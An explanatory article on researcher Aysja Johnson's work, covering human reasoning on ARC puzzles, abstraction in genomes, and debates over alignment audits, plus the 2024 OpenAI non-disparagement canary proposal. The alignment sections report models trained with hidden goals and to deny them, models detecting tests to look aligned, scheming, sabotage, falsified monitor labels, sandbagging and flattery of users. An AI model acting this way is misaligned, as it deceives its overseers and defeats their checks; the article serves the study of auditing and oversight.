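# Aysja Johnson on the difficulty of alignment research and the conduct of AI labs

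## Johnson's background and research on abstraction

Aysja Johnson is a researcher who studied human reasoning at New York University and has since written about abstraction, agency and the safety promises of AI companies. Most of this later writing appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, much of it as comments on other people's posts. Johnson has argued there that alignment is hard to study and to test. In 2024 Johnson proposed a response to the contracts that kept former OpenAI employees from criticising the company. Johnson has also criticised the rules by which Anthropic, a rival developer, decides what safeguards its models need.

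Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information useful for predicting or controlling it and drops the rest. For example, a weather forecaster needs the pressure and temperature of the air but can ignore the position of each molecule. Abstraction matters to alignment because people state their aims in abstractions. Someone who tells a machine to keep patients healthy relies on it to have a concept of health close enough to the human one.

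Johnson's documented career starts at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely consequences of human-level AI and lists Johnson as a past contributor. The group's author page credits Johnson with one article, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (2018). It is part of a series on how long machines take to go from the bottom of the human range to the top. Diabetic retinopathy, which doctors diagnose from images, is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar. Automated systems started just below the level of individual experts at this task and took about ten years to match them. The usual gold standard for the diagnosis is the pooled opinion of several experts, so the systems were measured against human judgment.

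Johnson then became a graduate student in New York University's computation and cognition lab, with an interest in "human sense-making" and open-ended reasoning, according to a biography on the conference site Underline. Johnson later worked independently, and in 2025 reportedly received $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to analyse the scaling policies of AI labs. EA Funds, the fund's parent organisation, has since closed it and launched a Transformative AI Fund in its place.

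### How people solve abstract puzzles

Johnson's main work from the New York years is an experiment. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 tasks meant to test general reasoning in machines. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, creating the entire answer grid and choosing its height and width. One task requires moving red and yellow shapes into line with a blue one. Another requires counting the objects and returning the most common kind. Each task has its own rule, so practice on one gives little direct help with the next.

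Chollet had designed all the tasks himself, which left it unclear whether they were hard for people too or only for machines. The winning program in a competition on the data-science site Kaggle had solved only 21% of the test tasks. In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) reported what they believed to be the first measurements of how well people did on the tasks. They recruited 95 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each of them 10 tasks drawn at random from a pool of 40. Participants had three attempts at each task and were told only whether each attempt was right. After the first attempt, before learning the result, they also wrote down the rule in their own words.

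Participants solved an average of 80% of their tasks according to the paper's abstract, and 8.38 out of 10 according to its body. The most common score was a perfect 10. On 65% of the tasks, at least 80% of participants succeeded, while 38.1% solved the hardest task. Participants had the most trouble with logic, rotations and reflections, and the least with simple recolouring.

The fair comparison is with the Kaggle winner's score on the same 40 tasks, 57.5%, which leaves a much narrower gap than the 21% does. The 40 tasks came from ARC's training set, and the team had left out any with an output larger than 15 by 15 cells or with more than one test grid. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) later tested 1,729 people across all 800 public tasks. They solved about 76% of the training tasks but only 64% of the harder evaluation set. Machines have since caught up. According to ARC Prize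 figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the successor test ARC-AGI-2, 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on an ARC-AGI-3 setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

So the 2021 scores matter less now than the evidence on how people reached them. Participants waited an average of 36 seconds before touching the grid, which Johnson and colleagues interpreted as time spent forming hypotheses. In the task with the red and yellow shapes, people took many different routes to the answer but passed through a few common intermediate states. Those states usually corresponded to whole objects, as participants drew or moved one complete shape before starting the next.

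Their mistakes had the same character. The most frequent wrong answers on that task had the right shapes in the right colours, correctly placed along one axis but not the other. The Kaggle program also got the colours right, but it stretched shapes badly and in one case seemed to wrap a shape around the edge of the grid. This evidence is only suggestive, because the team found closeness to the correct answer hard to quantify and judged it by eye, and the detailed comparison covers a single task.

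In their written rules, people used more words to describe the tasks that were failed more often (the correlation between average length and average accuracy was −0.50). People describing the same task also chose similar words. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was 0.41 within tasks, compared with 0.68 when the team shuffled descriptions between tasks. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because everyone describing a task is looking at the same coloured squares.

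Johnson and colleagues used these results to argue against theories in which the mind builds each new concept from a small, fixed set of primitives, as a programmer builds a program from the commands of a language. Their participants used a much wider range of concepts. A couple of them called a single pixel beside a box its "tail". People also decided flexibly whether a patch of cells was one object or two, depending on the task. Johnson and colleagues propose instead that people use ordinary language as a scaffold for their hypotheses, alongside or instead of an inner symbolic code. The link between length and difficulty fits that account, but it would also appear if complicated rules were harder both to find and to describe.

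### Abstraction in genomes

In *Why Are Bacteria So Simple?* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, Johnson looks for abstraction where no mind is involved. Bacteria appeared about a billion years before eukaryotes, the cells with a nucleus that make up every plant and animal, yet they have stayed small and mostly single-celled. Johnson's short answer is that bacteria have, on average, four to five orders of magnitude less DNA than eukaryotes. The essay must then explain why bacterial genomes stay short and what a long genome makes possible.

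One reason is energy. Bacteria produce ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's chemistry, along their cell membrane. If a round cell doubles in width, its surface grows fourfold and its contents eightfold, which leaves half as much energy for each unit of volume. Eukaryotes produce their ATP in mitochondria, small bodies inside the cell, and a bigger cell can hold more of them. Some *Thiomargarita*, the largest bacteria, reach a centimetre, but a nearly empty sac fills about three quarters of such a cell, so it has gained surface without much working volume. DNA also takes a lot of energy to maintain. Johnson puts the upkeep of one gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli* at about a ten-thousandth of the cell's energy, and that of all 4,000 at about a tenth. Those figures do not agree, since 4,000 ten-thousandths make 40%, but either total would be a large share of the cell's energy.

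The other reason is the strength of natural selection, which depends on population size. Suppose a population holds N copies of a gene, and one of them mutates in a way that neither helps nor harms the organism. Eventually, every copy of the gene will descend from just one of today's N copies. Each is equally likely to be that ancestor, so the mutation spreads to the whole population with probability 1/N. Johnson gives effective population sizes of about 10⁹ for bacteria, 10⁷ for yeast and 10⁴ for animals like humans. These figures are adjusted downward for factors such as uneven sex ratios.

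Population size affects genome length through DNA that is slightly harmful. For strictly neutral variants, a large population's lower 1/N chance is cancelled by the greater number of new variants it produces. But by a rule of thumb in population genetics, selection reliably removes a variant only if it lowers fitness by more than roughly 1/N. A useless stretch of DNA that lowers fitness by one part in a million is far above that threshold in bacteria and far below it in humans. This accounts for the contrast Johnson draws between bacteria, which are sensitive to additions of fewer than ten base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), and eukaryotes, which keep useless additions of more than ten thousand. Genetic parasites that copy themselves around the genome account for at least 45% of human DNA.

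Biologists disagree about how the two reasons fit together. Michael Lynch, whose work on genome evolution Johnson cites throughout, argues that mitochondria give no special energy advantage once cell size is taken into account. Johnson replied in the comments that the two reasons support each other, because the membrane keeps bacteria small, small organisms have enormous populations, and selection is strong in enormous populations. Johnson acknowledges not knowing why populations shrink as bodies grow, and guesses that competition for food is the reason.

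Spare DNA can give existing genes new uses. Suppose a cell accidentally copies a regulator, a gene that switches another gene on or off, and this one triggers the release of a stress hormone in the liver when toxins are present. A bacterium would probably lose the redundant copy, but a eukaryote can carry it for a very long time, during which the copy may mutate until it triggers the release of the same hormone somewhere else, such as in bruised skin. Biologists call this duplication and divergence. The hormone gene then has two independent uses, and Johnson calls a gene modular when many different operations can draw on it in this way. Bacteria tend to keep genes in operons, groups that switch on and off together, such as the *E. coli* operon for digesting the sugar lactose. Modular genes allow many more combinations. A neuron and a liver cell carry the same DNA but differ because different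 combinations of genes are active in each.

When experimenters activate the master gene Pax6 in a fly's leg, a whole eye grows there. Pax6 doesn't contain a plan of the eye, but it activates a hierarchy of other regulators that control the details of building one. Evolution can therefore move or multiply eyes by changing when and where this one gene is active. In the terms set out above, Pax6 is an abstraction useful for control, because one variable summarizes thousands of chemical steps.

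Johnson offers an explicitly speculative account of how such hierarchies arose. It starts with two genes, one for a hormone that drives food-seeking and one for an enzyme that breaks down glucose, each with its own regulator. A stressed cell would benefit from shutting down both. If one regulator is duplicated and the copy comes to control both genes, the copy then carries information about the stress of the organism as a whole. If this process repeats, some regulators begin to control other regulators.

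The most damaging reply came from a reader on Twitter, and another participant pasted it into the comments. The reader accepted most of the details but rejected the framing. According to the reader, bacteria do duplicate genes that they use heavily, and the copies sometimes diverge before the cell loses them, perhaps more often than in eukaryotes. Many bacterial genes lie outside operons, some bacterial systems are controlled by three or four regulators at once, and bacteria also have high-level regulators, often for states such as stress. The reader conceded that bacteria have generally failed to become multicellular, but attributed this to their cell wall and lack of a nucleus.

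If that is right, the claims that bacteria cannot get past the duplication step and that they have almost no higher-level control are both too strong. The stress regulators are a particular problem for the argument, because Johnson used stress as the example when imagining how abstraction begins. Johnson had also conceded in the thread that another example, bacteria dropping a resistance gene within hours once the antibiotic is gone, probably overstates the average case, since it may apply mostly to small detachable rings of DNA. A difference of degree remains. Bacteria have nothing like a gene that builds an eye, and the argument about population size gives a plausible reason why deep hierarchies would be rare among them.

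### Natural abstractions and alignment

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who also publishes on LessWrong, uses the same area of biology to support a more general claim. Wentworth (2023) notes in *The Plan* that mutation can connect almost any genetic regulator to any other, yet the networks found in real organisms do not look random. They are full of structure that people can understand, even though evolution did not select for being understandable. His explanation is that the world itself favours some summaries over others. Wentworth, not Johnson, developed the theory described below.

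Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed that most of the high-level concepts people use are natural in this sense. For many parts of the physical world, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away, and people recognise these summaries as objects and categories. A wide range of minds should therefore settle on similar ones. The standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer can soon predict only what follows from the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Even a superintelligence would face this limit unless it knew the starting positions perfectly.

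Abstraction matters for alignment because, if an AI system's concepts resemble human ones, developers could look inside the system for the concept that matches what they want and redirect its problem-solving towards that concept. Wentworth calls this redirection retargeting the search. He argues that current methods of reading neural networks are not good enough for this, because researchers pick a convenient unit, such as the single neuron, and assume that each unit stands for one concept, but the units turn out to respond to several unrelated things. With a theory of abstraction, researchers would know which units to look for.

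The ARC experiment offers only weak support for the hypothesis. Its participants agreed on objects and often on words, but they were all humans with a common language, and the hypothesis concerns minds that differ in both species and language.

Wentworth's main mathematical tool is the natural latent. Take a system with parts X₁, X₂ and so on, and a summary Λ of the whole. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

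- **Mediation:** given Λ, the parts are independent of one another, so that knowing one part tells an observer nothing further about the rest.
- **Redundancy:** an observer can recover Λ even when any one part is missing.

A thousand flips of a bent coin illustrate both conditions. A run of heads suggests that more will follow, but only because it is evidence about the coin's bias. The flips satisfy mediation because anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about one flip from the others. They satisfy redundancy because any 999 of them are enough to estimate the bias closely. With only two flips, redundancy fails because a single flip gives very little information about the coin.

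The two conditions together determine what information the summary contains. Suppose two observers study a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, and arrive at different natural latents, Λ and M. By redundancy, M can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. So, given Λ, the value of M worked out from X₁ is independent of the value worked out from X₂. These are the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it does not vary. Λ therefore determines M, and by the same argument with the roles swapped, M determines Λ. The observers may use different labels, but they have the same information. In real systems, both the conditions and the conclusion hold only approximately.

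The result is of limited use for alignment because it guarantees agreement only where a natural latent exists, and leaves open whether "health" or "harm" is one. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* doubted that natural latents exist for concepts such as love and humour, which may depend on how human minds in particular work. According to the update itself, natural latents also indicate what information a good summary must carry, but reveal much less about the form in which a mind would store it or the laws that connect one summary to another. Wentworth's main effort had by then moved to finding the next piece of the theory.

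The fullest published critique is *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), which formally proves several of Wentworth's results and then questions the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Wentworth regards abstraction as the bottleneck in agent foundations, the research that tries to establish what agents, goals and optimisation are. Chan, Lang and Jenner found it plausible that abstraction matters there, but were less sure that it is necessary, or even a good place to start. Wentworth replied that outsiders should not expect to find this clear yet, because people come to see the need for a theory of abstraction by trying agent foundations themselves and repeatedly failing for lack of one. That may well be how he came to the view, but it gives sceptics very little they can check.

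## Why Johnson thinks alignment is hard to study and to test

Johnson also thinks alignment research lacks some of its basic concepts, and argues for this from the history of science, which sceptics can check. In a December 2023 comment, Johnson disagreed with Nora Ammann, another researcher in the field, about where work on agency should begin. One approach starts from a known alignment problem and works back to a theory that would solve it. Johnson wanted more people to puzzle over agency itself first, and cited Claude Shannon, Charles Darwin and Michael Faraday as precedents.

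Working backward from a problem is risky when researchers have stated it in confused terms, because the confusion carries over into their search for a solution. But they can at least check whether a theory helps with the problem, which they can't do in open-ended work.

### Theory without experiments

That missing check was the subject of a longer dispute in August 2025. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) tried to explain why researchers in that field rarely run experiments. Powerful agents do not exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them. In Altair's view, researchers also already have plenty of information about agents but do not understand it. Altair takes Alan Turing as an example to follow, because he worked out the theory of computation in 1936, probably without running experiments to resolve the difficulties he met.

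An anonymous commenter who does not work on AI safety objected that examples like this mislead, because people remember the few pieces of abstract mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the great majority that never did. The commenter said that attempts at difficult science that ignore experiment "almost universally fail".

Johnson replied with a list of foundational ideas that came from philosophical or mathematical thinking. It included Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Turing machines, and Leo Szilard's proposed answer to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to produce useful work without using energy by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. Johnson accepted that there is a selection effect but said that most experiments are forgotten too. A low success rate also doesn't measure how valuable the successes are, and Johnson credits this kind of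 thinking with a very large share of scientific progress.

This is a good answer to the argument from low odds. It is a weaker answer to the commenter's rejoinder that experiments are how scientists found the flaws in early versions of those theories and threw out the theories that were wrong. A theory that nobody can test may survive for years because it is elegant. Turing machines look like the best exception, because a definition of computation needs no experiments. But two other commenters pointed out that Turing was probably trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and that the use in building computers came later. If so, he is one of the lucky survivors that the objection describes.

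Altair answered that "no experiments" did not mean no contact with reality. After more than three years of work, Altair had no theory ready to check, but expected to apply one to real systems once it existed. Another participant, Mateusz Bagiński, said the dispute depends on whether agency is like computation, where careful thought was enough to find the right definitions, or like complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but must observe and simulate to learn the rest. Nobody in the thread could show which comparison is right.

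There was one small sign that such theory can be informative about existing systems. Cole Wyeth predicted that language models would, without extra training, be reasonably good at approximating an idealised prediction method that favours patterns a short program can generate. They apparently are, although Wyeth called the connection very loose.

### What a passed test can show

Johnson, who posts on LessWrong as aysja, argued in several comments during 2025 that alignment researchers lack a measurement worth trusting, though critics who ask for feedback assume they have one. Johnson's reasoning is that a score is informative only if it tracks the property people care about, and researchers don't understand neural networks well enough to know whether it does. In most fields, Johnson argues, a poor measure merely adds error, but an AI system that was working against its testers would look for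 the places where the measure fails and hide its worst behaviour there.

An audit's value depends on the share of misaligned models it catches. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer puts the chance that a new model is misaligned at 10%, and has an audit that passes every aligned model. If the audit catches 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If it catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. The developer can measure the catch rate only on models whose flaws are already known. Johnson claims that the rate for unknown flaws could be very different, and would probably get worse as models became more capable.

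Johnson also argued that the results of behavioural evaluations, which judge a model by what it does or says and not by how it computes, are hard to interpret. In a March 2025 comment on the post "Anthropic, and taking 'technical philosophy' more seriously", Johnson gave the example of a model that writes a security hole into some code. It is often impossible to tell from the code alone whether the model did so on purpose or by mistake. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task may be reliably able to do it or may have been lucky, and one that fails may have had a badly worded prompt. Johnson concluded that no assessment possible at the time could make anyone reasonably sure that a model was safe. In the same comment, Johnson made a separate argument about Anthropic's policy, doubting that the company would ever pause development.

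### The auditing game

Much of the disagreement concerns one experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One group trained a model to have a hidden aim, and four other teams investigated it without knowing what the first group had done. Such an investigation, which tries to find out whether a model has hidden or unwanted aims, is called an alignment audit.

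The planted aim concerned reward models, which are AI systems that imitate human judgment and score chatbots' answers as part of their training. The first group invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. It taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, that these errors were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. Anthropic concluded that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models, because the 52 behaviours were connected only by the belief that reward models score them highly. The group also trained the model never to admit this aim.

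Three of the four teams found the aim and listed the 52 errors. Only those three could search a sample of the training data. In the fastest case, a single researcher found the incriminating documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into "features", which are easier to interpret than single neurons. Anthropic was astonished at first because the tool seemed to have extracted a secret from the model. It then found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same prompt, turned up the documents equally well.

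The autoencoder did have one advantage over searching the data for similar text, which found only more recipes when the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. Some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors. By switching these features on and off, the researchers could show that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment with four teams, and noted that real flaws may not be explained by a small set of documents. The result shows that skilled people can find a secret when the training data spells it out. It is weak evidence that they could find an aim that a model picked up gradually from millions of ordinary examples.

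### The case for "bumpers"

Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman is more hopeful in *Putting up Bumpers* (April 2025). He argues that developers who cannot reliably align a model at the first attempt can still catch and fix their failures, just as a child new to bowling will hit some pins if bumpers block the gutters.

Developers would train a model and audit it at several stages by many different methods. When they saw a warning sign, they would look for the approximate cause, rewind the training and try again. They would release the model once it appeared well aligned, and keep watching it. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans. Bowman expects this process to finish after a fairly small number of rounds, and thinks the resulting model would very likely be aligned.

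The plan is a response to a lack of time. Bowman agrees that nobody understands alignment well enough to predict whether a training run will succeed, and thinks that reaching that understanding could take many years, while models able to automate AI research may arrive sooner. The plan covers only systems at about the level of human experts. To avoid being caught, such a system would have to hide a harmful intention in both its written reasoning and its internal activity, and tell real opportunities from tests. Bowman thinks it could not get past half a dozen good methods at once.

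Whether that is right depends on how independent the methods are. If each of six methods misses half of all misaligned models, and the misses are unrelated, only about 1.6% of such models get past all six. If all six fail for the same reason, for example because the model recognises when it is being tested, half get through. Bowman calls the methods "largely-independent" and wants researchers to test them together by building models designed to evade them. He also warns that each round of retraining selects slightly for models that evade detection. With excellent versions of every method, a developer might run thousands of rounds safely, but with only two or three methods, even a handful of rounds could be unsafe.

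Johnson replied that bumpers seem useful but are not a plan to solve misalignment. The main evidence that detection is feasible came from the auditing game, which used a planted flaw. The researchers thought that data access might also have made the task unrealistically easy. One of the teams' methods was to ask the model how honest or evil it was, and Johnson doubted that more capable models would keep giving useful answers. The evidence did not change Johnson's initial view that catching deception might be "essentially intractable" with current tools and close variants. Johnson suggested that Bowman say developers can "possibly" solve the problem of catching misalignment.

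Johnson and Bowman agree more than this exchange suggests. Bowman also expects the approach to start failing once systems are much better than people at reasoning, and hopes that trustworthy AI researchers will by then help to find something better. He admits that using it means largely giving up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety. They still disagree about whether detection will work on systems of roughly human ability, and later evidence helps with that question.

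### Scores on planted flaws

Anthropic soon automated the game. Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025) reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that AI agents could uncover a planted goal by themselves, and that the company was using them to help audit its Claude models. This made audits practical to repeat. Marks (2025) therefore proposed in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that researchers judge a new auditing tool by how much it raises an agent's success rate on a standard set of test models. Alignment research would then have a measure of progress like those in other parts of machine learning, where researchers mostly agree on which numbers should improve.

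Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, rejected the whole idea, because great advances in science change which quantities people think are worth measuring. Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none, but asked for a specific reason to think this one was bad. Johnson's comment offers one, that features may be the wrong units for describing how a model thinks, and that dangerous thinking may take a form the tools cannot detect. Finding planted flaws would then be little evidence that the tools can find natural ones. Johnson would hesitate to call a new model aligned because it passed an audit, even one that had found the planted problem every time.

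Marks had raised part of this worry in the post itself, writing that it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence came from planted flaws. But because researchers know which flaws they planted, they can check whether an audit finds all of them, as well as whether what it finds is real. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that works on containing untrustworthy AI, added in the comments that current models are bad at keeping secrets, which makes simple questioning very effective. He did not expect this to hold for the systems that worried him most.

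The test models have since become more varied. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret political loyalties, and the models do not admit to these behaviours when asked. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain language. Auditing agents with this tool can identify a planted flaw even without the training data, which determined success in the original game. This weakens the complaint that audits succeed only when the training data contains the answer, but it does not resolve Johnson's complaint about the step from planted flaws to natural ones.

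### Audits of models without planted flaws

For that step, the useful evidence comes from ordinary models, in which nobody has planted flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* quotes its most concerning finding about Opus 4, a willingness to follow many types of clearly harmful instructions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined an early version at Anthropic's request and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version. The tests found both problems before release.

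The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist was not reassured, arguing that if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes their tests, they will end up with a model that passes, whether or not it is aligned. Anthropic staff disputed that description of their process and said the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. The main argument for releasing it, they said, was that it was too weak to cause a catastrophe. Johnson answered that this made the problem more urgent, because Anthropic was aiming for models that improve themselves, perhaps within a year or so, and had not explained how tests with a substantial chance of complete failure would become almost certain to work in that time.

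Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later in 2025, shows how a score can fail to measure what it is supposed to. On the company's existing tests its rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed its internal signal for "this is a test", the rate rose to roughly 8%. Bowman had relied in part on models having difficulty telling tests from real use, and they had less difficulty than hoped.

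The episode also counts against the strongest version of Johnson's view. The researchers noticed that the score had become unreliable and used interpretability tools to partly correct it, without a general theory of neural networks. Those tools might fail on a model that hid its awareness better, but partial understanding helped a good deal in this case.

Anthropic has since worked on making its tests harder to recognise, including through a January 2026 update to Petri, its automated auditing tool. In the same month it reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly, which is much easier to detect than the careful deceiver in Johnson's argument. In July 2026 it published case studies of leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AI systems.

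Observers still disagree about how misaligned current models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most of them "pretty well aligned", although he thinks the problem as a whole is unsolved. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that try to look successful and make little effort on tasks that are hard to check. If people cannot agree on whether models in daily use are aligned, there is no settled standard for checking an audit score.

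The record gives stronger support to Johnson's claim that scores can stop tracking alignment than to the claim that detection is close to impossible. It cannot settle the second claim, because a model that hid its aims perfectly would leave the same record as an aligned one. As a partial test, Marks suggested auditing released models whose flaws came to light only later, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. This would measure how often audits miss natural flaws, but only flaws that somebody eventually noticed.

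## The 2024 proposal on OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

If tests cannot show whether a model is safe, outsiders depend more on what the people who worked on it are willing to say. In May 2024 the public learned that many former OpenAI employees had signed non-disparagement agreements, contracts in which they promised not to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the document OpenAI gave to departing staff forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the share-like units they had already earned, which were often worth millions of dollars.

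Secrecy agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but threatening to take back pay that people have already earned is unusual. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, expecting to lose his equity, and so was free to describe its terms in public.

On 22 May, Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign and resisted when they asked for more time to consult a lawyer. After one man did get legal advice, OpenAI threatened to bar him from tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI could therefore make his equity nearly worthless to him and still truthfully say it had never taken anyone's equity away.

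Chief executive Sam Altman had apologised on 18 May for the clause about cancelling equity, and said he had not known about it. But his signature was on the 2023 incorporation documents of the company that holds the equity, and those documents gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel the equity or block its sale.

### The list of former staff

On 30 May 2024, Johnson and Adam Scholl published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* on LessWrong. They had compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed a non-disparagement agreement, though they did not know how many had. In the post, they first counted only three people who had publicly reported being free of the agreement after signing it, and later raised this to five.

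Johnson and Scholl were most worried about former employees whose new jobs involved judging AI companies. In the first version, they counted at least 12 people in AI policy and six in safety evaluations, and named nine in senior positions. Some worked at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, and others at METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Johnson and Scholl thought it would be hard to trust people to evaluate or regulate AI if they were legally barred from criticising one of its leading developers. They asked anyone on the list who was not bound by the agreement to tell them.

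The authors soon removed four of the nine names. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said they had never signed. Irving had left before any of his equity vested. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, had signed but said she had recently been released. The authors also replaced the counts of 12 and six with the vaguer "a variety of former employees".

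So three of the nine people named as examples had never made the promise. Although the nine were not a random sample, this suggests that the figure of 500 is also too high. Naming people before checking with them was unfair to those three, though it got answers that were otherwise hard to get.

### How silence can be informative

The proposal takes its name from the warrant canary. An American company that receives a secret government demand for customer data may not be allowed to reveal it. Some companies therefore publish a statement that they have never received one. If a demand arrives, the company deletes the statement so that readers can infer it received one.

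A non-disparagement canary is a former employee's public statement that they are not bound by a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI's former staff had not posted such statements in advance, so they could not signal an agreement by deleting one. Johnson and Scholl relied instead on the people who were free to speak. A commenter gave the example of Bob and Joe saying that OpenAI has released them, which makes Alice's silence more conspicuous.

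One commenter pointed out that the proposal also differs in its legal basis from warrant canaries, which work because the US government has much less power to make people say something false than to forbid them to speak. Private contracts can require speech, so a company might write its next agreement to defeat the canary, for example by requiring people to deny having signed it. The commenter still expected the proposal to work for existing agreements, because OpenAI was unlikely to sue someone for failing to volunteer a lie.

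A former employee's silence is stronger evidence of a non-disparagement agreement when more of the people who are free to speak do so. In a hypothetical group of 100 former employees, 50 are bound by such agreements and never speak. If 10% of the 50 who are free to speak do so, 95 people stay silent, and the chance that a silent person is bound rises only from 50% to 50/95, or about 53%. If 80% of the free people speak, 60 people stay silent and the chance rises to 50/60, or about 83%. In general, if p is the starting chance that someone is bound and s is the share of free people who speak, the chance for a silent person is p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s)).

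### Had OpenAI released nearly everyone?

By the time the post appeared, OpenAI had promised to release its former employees from these agreements. Its statement of 22 May excluded cases where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported the next day that the release covered a majority of past employees. In a comment at about that time, Johnson thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that OpenAI had left out many prominent safety researchers, who would be unable to say so.

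Piper disagreed in the comments on the post. She was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone whose agreement was not mutual, and she was not surprised that most of them said nothing in public. In the terms of the example, she started with a much lower chance that a person was still bound, and she expected few free people to speak. If the starting chance is 5% and 10% of free people speak, a person's silence raises it only to about 5.5%.

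The replies to Piper accepted that ordinary former employees might keep quiet, but not that people in policy and evaluation jobs would. An agreement still in force seemed to disqualify someone from most such jobs, so anyone free of one had a strong reason to say so. This supports using something like the 80% figure for this group. But the result also depends on the starting chance that a person is still bound. If that chance is 5%, and 80% of those who are free would say so, a person's silence raises it only to about 21%.

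Four of the nine people named in the post reported being free, but this is inconclusive. The other five could have been bound, or they could equally have been free and not replied.

Piper's private conversations are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to make a public statement. About half a dozen former employees whom she had interviewed before the releases later told her that OpenAI had released them. This is a small sample, and if OpenAI had released only 80% of former staff, there would still be about a one in four chance that six chosen at random had all been released. But many others told Piper the same thing, and nobody contacted her anonymously to report having been left out.

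This makes a widespread failure to release people unlikely. A failure to release a small group of important people is harder to rule out, and the exception for mutual agreements did exclude such a group. Piper believed the group included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI.

Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email that released him from his promise not to criticise the company but did not mention his promise to keep the agreement secret. He therefore felt unable to announce the release, and did so only after asking the company for permission. William Saunders, another former employee, replied that his own email had covered the whole agreement. Schlatter concluded that the problem might affect only people who had left before 2019, when OpenAI began to tie the agreements to equity.

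### What the agreements restricted

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had recently been under one of the agreements and still had a financial interest in the company, thought Johnson and Scholl had misread the contract. They had written that it prohibited any action that might damage OpenAI's finances. The relevant clause barred interference with the company's relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and others, which Hilton thought was meant to stop people from stealing those relationships.

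On 1 June the authors added a note describing this objection. They said that they were not lawyers and were not confident Hilton was wrong, and they promised to update the post if they came to agree. One of them defended the broader reading in the comments, arguing that "interference" in contracts usually means anything that disrupts or damages a business.

The wording favours Hilton, because it lists particular relationships and a new regulation could make OpenAI less valuable without interfering with any of them. But the next sentence of the clause prohibited disparaging statements to any third party that were "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Another clause made signatories liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, so someone about to publish a harsh evaluation of an OpenAI model still had reason to worry.

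Hilton also doubted that the agreements had affected people's official work, because people in policy and evaluation jobs already avoid disparaging companies so as not to seem partisan, and some of them have to give up their equity anyway. He nevertheless called the agreements "highly inappropriate" and thought they did more damage when the signer was prominent. Another commenter wanted evidence that an agreement had changed what somebody said before accusing them of a serious breach of trust. The reply was that such evidence is nearly impossible to get, because outsiders can't tell a person who is barred from criticising OpenAI from one who has no criticism to make. This difficulty is a good reason to require disclosure from people in these jobs, but it doesn't justify assuming that any one of them kept something back.

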